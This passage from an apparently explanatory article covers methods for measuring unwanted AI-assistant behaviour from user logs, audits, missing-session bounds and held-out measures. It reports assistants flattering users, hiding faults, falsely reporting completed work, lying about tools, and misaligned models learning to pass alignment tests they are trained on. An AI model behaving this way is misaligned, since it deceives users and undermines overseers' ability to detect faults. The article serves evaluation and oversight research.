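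P(unwanted | behaviour) = P(unwanted) · P(button | behaviour) / P(button)

The result depends mostly on the assumption about willingness. If people press the button for 5% of the suggestions they expand to read in full, the formula implies that 125% of these were unwanted, which is impossible. The likely explanation is that people who have read a whole suggestion are more willing to judge it.

Milli and colleagues ran into this problem when they applied the method to notifications on Twitter. Their anchor was a button labelled "See less often", and they assumed that nobody who pressed it valued the notification. But users were more likely to press it after clicking on a notification, probably because they wanted to see the tweet before judging it. In a model that ignored this pattern, clicking on a notification lowered the estimated chance that the user valued it from 50% to 32%. When the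 researchers accounted for the pattern, the estimate rose to 65%. In the corrected model, the estimate was 93% for notifications that users replied to and 95% for those they lingered on for more than 12 seconds.

The method also estimated a 0% chance that users who turned off notifications altogether had valued the ones they saw around that time. I would not take this figure literally. The calculation can produce negative probabilities, which the researchers raised to zero, and they linked each opt-out to any notification the user had seen within a day of it. Someone who turned notifications off because their phone kept buzzing in meetings would be counted as disliking the tweets they had just been shown.

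The exact percentages also depend on a guess about how much of the assistant's output is unwanted overall. If only 10% of the writing assistant's suggestions were unwanted, the figure for rewritten ones would fall from 75% to 15%. The method's ranking of behaviours is more reliable, because changing the guess multiplies every estimate by the same factor.

Choosing an anchor requires knowing why people use it. Milli and colleagues warn against treating Twitter's favourite button as proof that users value a tweet, since some people press it to bookmark the tweet or end a conversation. A thumbs-up would be a poor anchor for an assistant that flatters people. An anchor for whether users wanted a behaviour does not distinguish a wrong objective from poor ability. To help distinguish them, the developer could try a narrower button, such as "it did something I didn't ask for", though users would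 also press this after misunderstandings and could not report faults they had missed.

### Comparing flagged cases with ordinary ones

Experts eventually have to read the conversations. Their audit should include both flagged sessions, such as those that users abandoned, and randomly chosen sessions of similar length and topic. Matching the sessions avoids a weakness of OpenAI's sentiment study, in which length alone might explain why violations were twice as common. The experts should judge every session without knowing which were flagged, and decide for each fault whether a more capable assistant with the same aim would have avoided it.

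Controls can rule out an explanation that looks obvious from the flagged cases alone, as they did for refusals in Liu and colleagues' study of chat complaints. The reviews of overridden kidney alerts had no control sample of accepted alerts, which would have shown how often doctors followed mistaken ones.

Experts have to read many conversations to audit for rare violations. If 4% of flagged conversations and 2% of controls contain a violation, they have to read about 1,100 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rates are 40% and 20%, about 80 of each are enough.

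Experts can also test their verdict about ability by giving the same conversation to a stronger model. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) describe doing this on a large scale by removing the assistant's last reply from each recorded conversation and having another model write a new one. They used this method to compare five OpenAI models. One of them, GPT-5.1, had introduced a habit of running superficial web searches as if the search tool were a calculator. A fault that first appears in a newer model is unlikely to come from a lack of ability. A fault that disappears is harder to interpret, because the newer model may be more capable, have different aims, or both.

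The investigator should also ask users from both groups why they acted as they did, preferably the same day. If people who stayed report the same annoyances as people who left, those annoyances don't explain why anyone left. Users' behaviour can confirm or undermine their answers, as in the earlier table of rival explanations.

### Allowing for sessions that never reach the log

Neither experts nor surveys can reach a session that nobody recorded. SWE-chat, for example, is missing the sessions in which developers abandoned everything the agent did. A language model rated the recorded sessions for success, and they averaged 73.2 out of 100. Baumann and colleagues calculated how much lower the true average could be if some share of all sessions, a, were missing and each deserved a score of zero:

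true average = (1 − a) · 73.2

The last column of the table adds the opposite extreme, in which every missing session deserved 100.

| Share of all sessions missing | Average if they score 0 | Average if they score 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65.9 | 75.9 |
| 20% | 58.6 | 78.6 |
| 30% | 51.2 | 81.2 |

If a fifth of all sessions were missing, the true average could be anywhere between 58.6 and 78.6, based on the data alone. The lower end is more plausible because people rarely abandon good work, but some abandoned sessions must have been useful. For example, a developer may learn from an agent's failed attempt that an idea won't work.

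The same arithmetic is useful for comparing two versions of an assistant. Suppose a new version averages 76 in the recorded sessions, almost three points above the old one. If users abandon an additional 4% of all sessions with the new version, and those sessions are worthless, the improvement disappears.

The bound doesn't show how many sessions are missing. To find out, a developer has to count sessions when they start, before anyone can abandon them. Experiments can avoid part of the problem by dividing the number of people who return by the number originally assigned to a version, as the three-week test of the newly trained assistant did. The developer can also contact a random sample of the people who left, which narrows the range even if only half of them answer.

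### Keeping some measures out of training

All these designs become less reliable if the developer trains the assistant on the measure that the investigator is using. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, illustrates this with a calculation. Suppose 10% of a developer's training methods produce an aligned model, and a test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. Of 1,000 models, 90 aligned and 90 misaligned models would pass. If the developer uses the test only to reject finished models, a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned.

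If the developer instead trains the models to pass the test, and a misaligned model can learn to pass with only a small change, nearly all 1,000 will pass but only about 100 of them (10%) will be aligned. Passing would then be almost no evidence of alignment. The 50% follows from the assumptions, while the post presents the 10% as a likely outcome. The post also concedes that rejecting models that fail helps little when aligned models are rare and the test is weak. If 1% of models are aligned and they are only twice as likely to pass, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned.

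A developer has to train on something, so it cannot hold back every measure. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to that post, argues that some measures are more useful in training and others when held back, and that what a developer leaves out of training determines how well it can measure alignment later.

The reserved measures need to fail in different ways from the ones used in training. Suppose a company trains on typed complaints and reserves how often people switch the assistant off as a check. If the assistant learns to flatter users, both figures will fall, and the company will wrongly take the drop in switch-offs as confirmation that the assistant has improved. The table lists measures that are more independent, for cases where complaints fall without the assistant getting better.

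| Why complaints fell | What to measure separately |
|---|---|
| The assistant attempts less | The share of requests that end in a finished task |
| It hides its faults | Whether its claims match files, bookings or other records |
| It changes users' minds | Users' views, compared with those of people who did not use it |
| Dissatisfied users leave | The share of all original users who are still active |

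If complaints fall by a third and none of these measures improves, the company should suspect the training. Composer's needless questions were discovered this way, by counting how often it edited code.

Meta's unsuccessful version 12 is another example. It scored high on conversations with ordinary users, but on conversations from Meta's internal testers, the same scoring model rated it above its predecessor only 43.7% of the time. Nie and colleagues now treat a large gap between the two results as a warning. They also evaluate each version with a second scoring model that they do not use in reinforcement learning. This second model is a limited safeguard, because both scoring models started from the same version of Llama and were trained on the same kind of annotators' preferences, so they may well make the same mistakes.

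Even a measure that never enters training becomes less reliable if a developer keeps using it to choose between models, because part of any score is luck and the model with the highest score has usually been lucky. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes a test on Chatbot Arena in which researchers submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them, and the margin of error was about 20 points either way. Meta tested 27 private variants there before releasing Llama 4. If all 27 had been equally good and had the same margin of error, the best score would have been about 20 points too high on average.

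Testing the winner again on new users removes this kind of luck. When new data are scarce, the developer can limit what the analyst learns from each test on reserved data. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a procedure that compares each result on the training data with the corresponding result on the reserved data. If the two are close, the analyst learns only that they agree; otherwise, the analyst receives the reserved-data result with random noise added.

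Revealing little about test results limits how far the next model can adapt to the reserved data. Ten yes-or-no answers can form only 1,024 sequences, so if a test has a one-in-a-million chance of misleading the developer about a model chosen in advance, it has at most about a one-in-a-thousand chance after those ten answers. An AI company could have a separate team hold the reserved data and tell the product team only whether a model has passed.

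This protects against luck, but not against a flaw in the measure. If users everywhere rate flattery higher, a developer who picks the highest-rated of 27 models will tend to pick a flattering one, and new users will rate it highly too. Only a different kind of measure, such as checking whether the answers were true, would reveal the mistake.

### What outsiders can check

Almost all of these designs require logs or live users that only the company has. Outside researchers generally can't see private conversations, for good reason, since people tell assistants about their health, work and families. Sheahan and Carroll tested whether public conversations could be used instead. They took about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, had each of the five OpenAI models write a new final reply, and used a language model to count about 18 kinds of unwanted behaviour. They then compared the rates with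 those in real ChatGPT conversations.

The public data predicted the real rates for recent models to within a factor of about three on average. That is surprisingly accurate for conversations that were two to three years old, and enough to tell a common fault from a rare one. But if the predicted rate is 0.1%, the real rate could easily be 0.03% or 0.3%, so an outsider could not use the method to check a company's claim that it had cut a fault by a third. Outsiders also usually cannot see a model's private reasoning. Hiding that reasoning from the judge raised the average error only from 3.6-fold to 4-fold, though it mattered much more for detecting concealed uncertainty.

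The errors were about 37 times larger for six kinds of fault in agents' work, including false reports of completed work and lies about tools. Outsiders would particularly want to measure these faults because they are among the most likely signs of a wrong objective. WildChat contains few conversations involving agents' work, and about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had only one or two user messages.

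A more basic limitation of the substitute for studying avoidance is that no user ever reads the new reply, which comes at the end of the conversation. Outsiders can estimate how often a model misbehaves, but not whether users would have complained, left or thanked it. To learn that, they need logs of real reactions, and the people who agree to share those may not be typical. WildChat's users knew their conversations would become public, which probably discouraged the most sensitive ones.

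Sheahan and Carroll suggest that AI companies check public collections of consented conversations against their private data, so that outsiders know how far to trust the public collections. A company could also run an outside group's analysis on its own logs and publish only the totals, although the group would have to trust the company to run it properly. Researchers who want more control can recruit their own users for an open model, as Kirk and colleagues did. They can then change the model's objective and record every user who leaves, but the results may not hold for the commercial assistants most people use.
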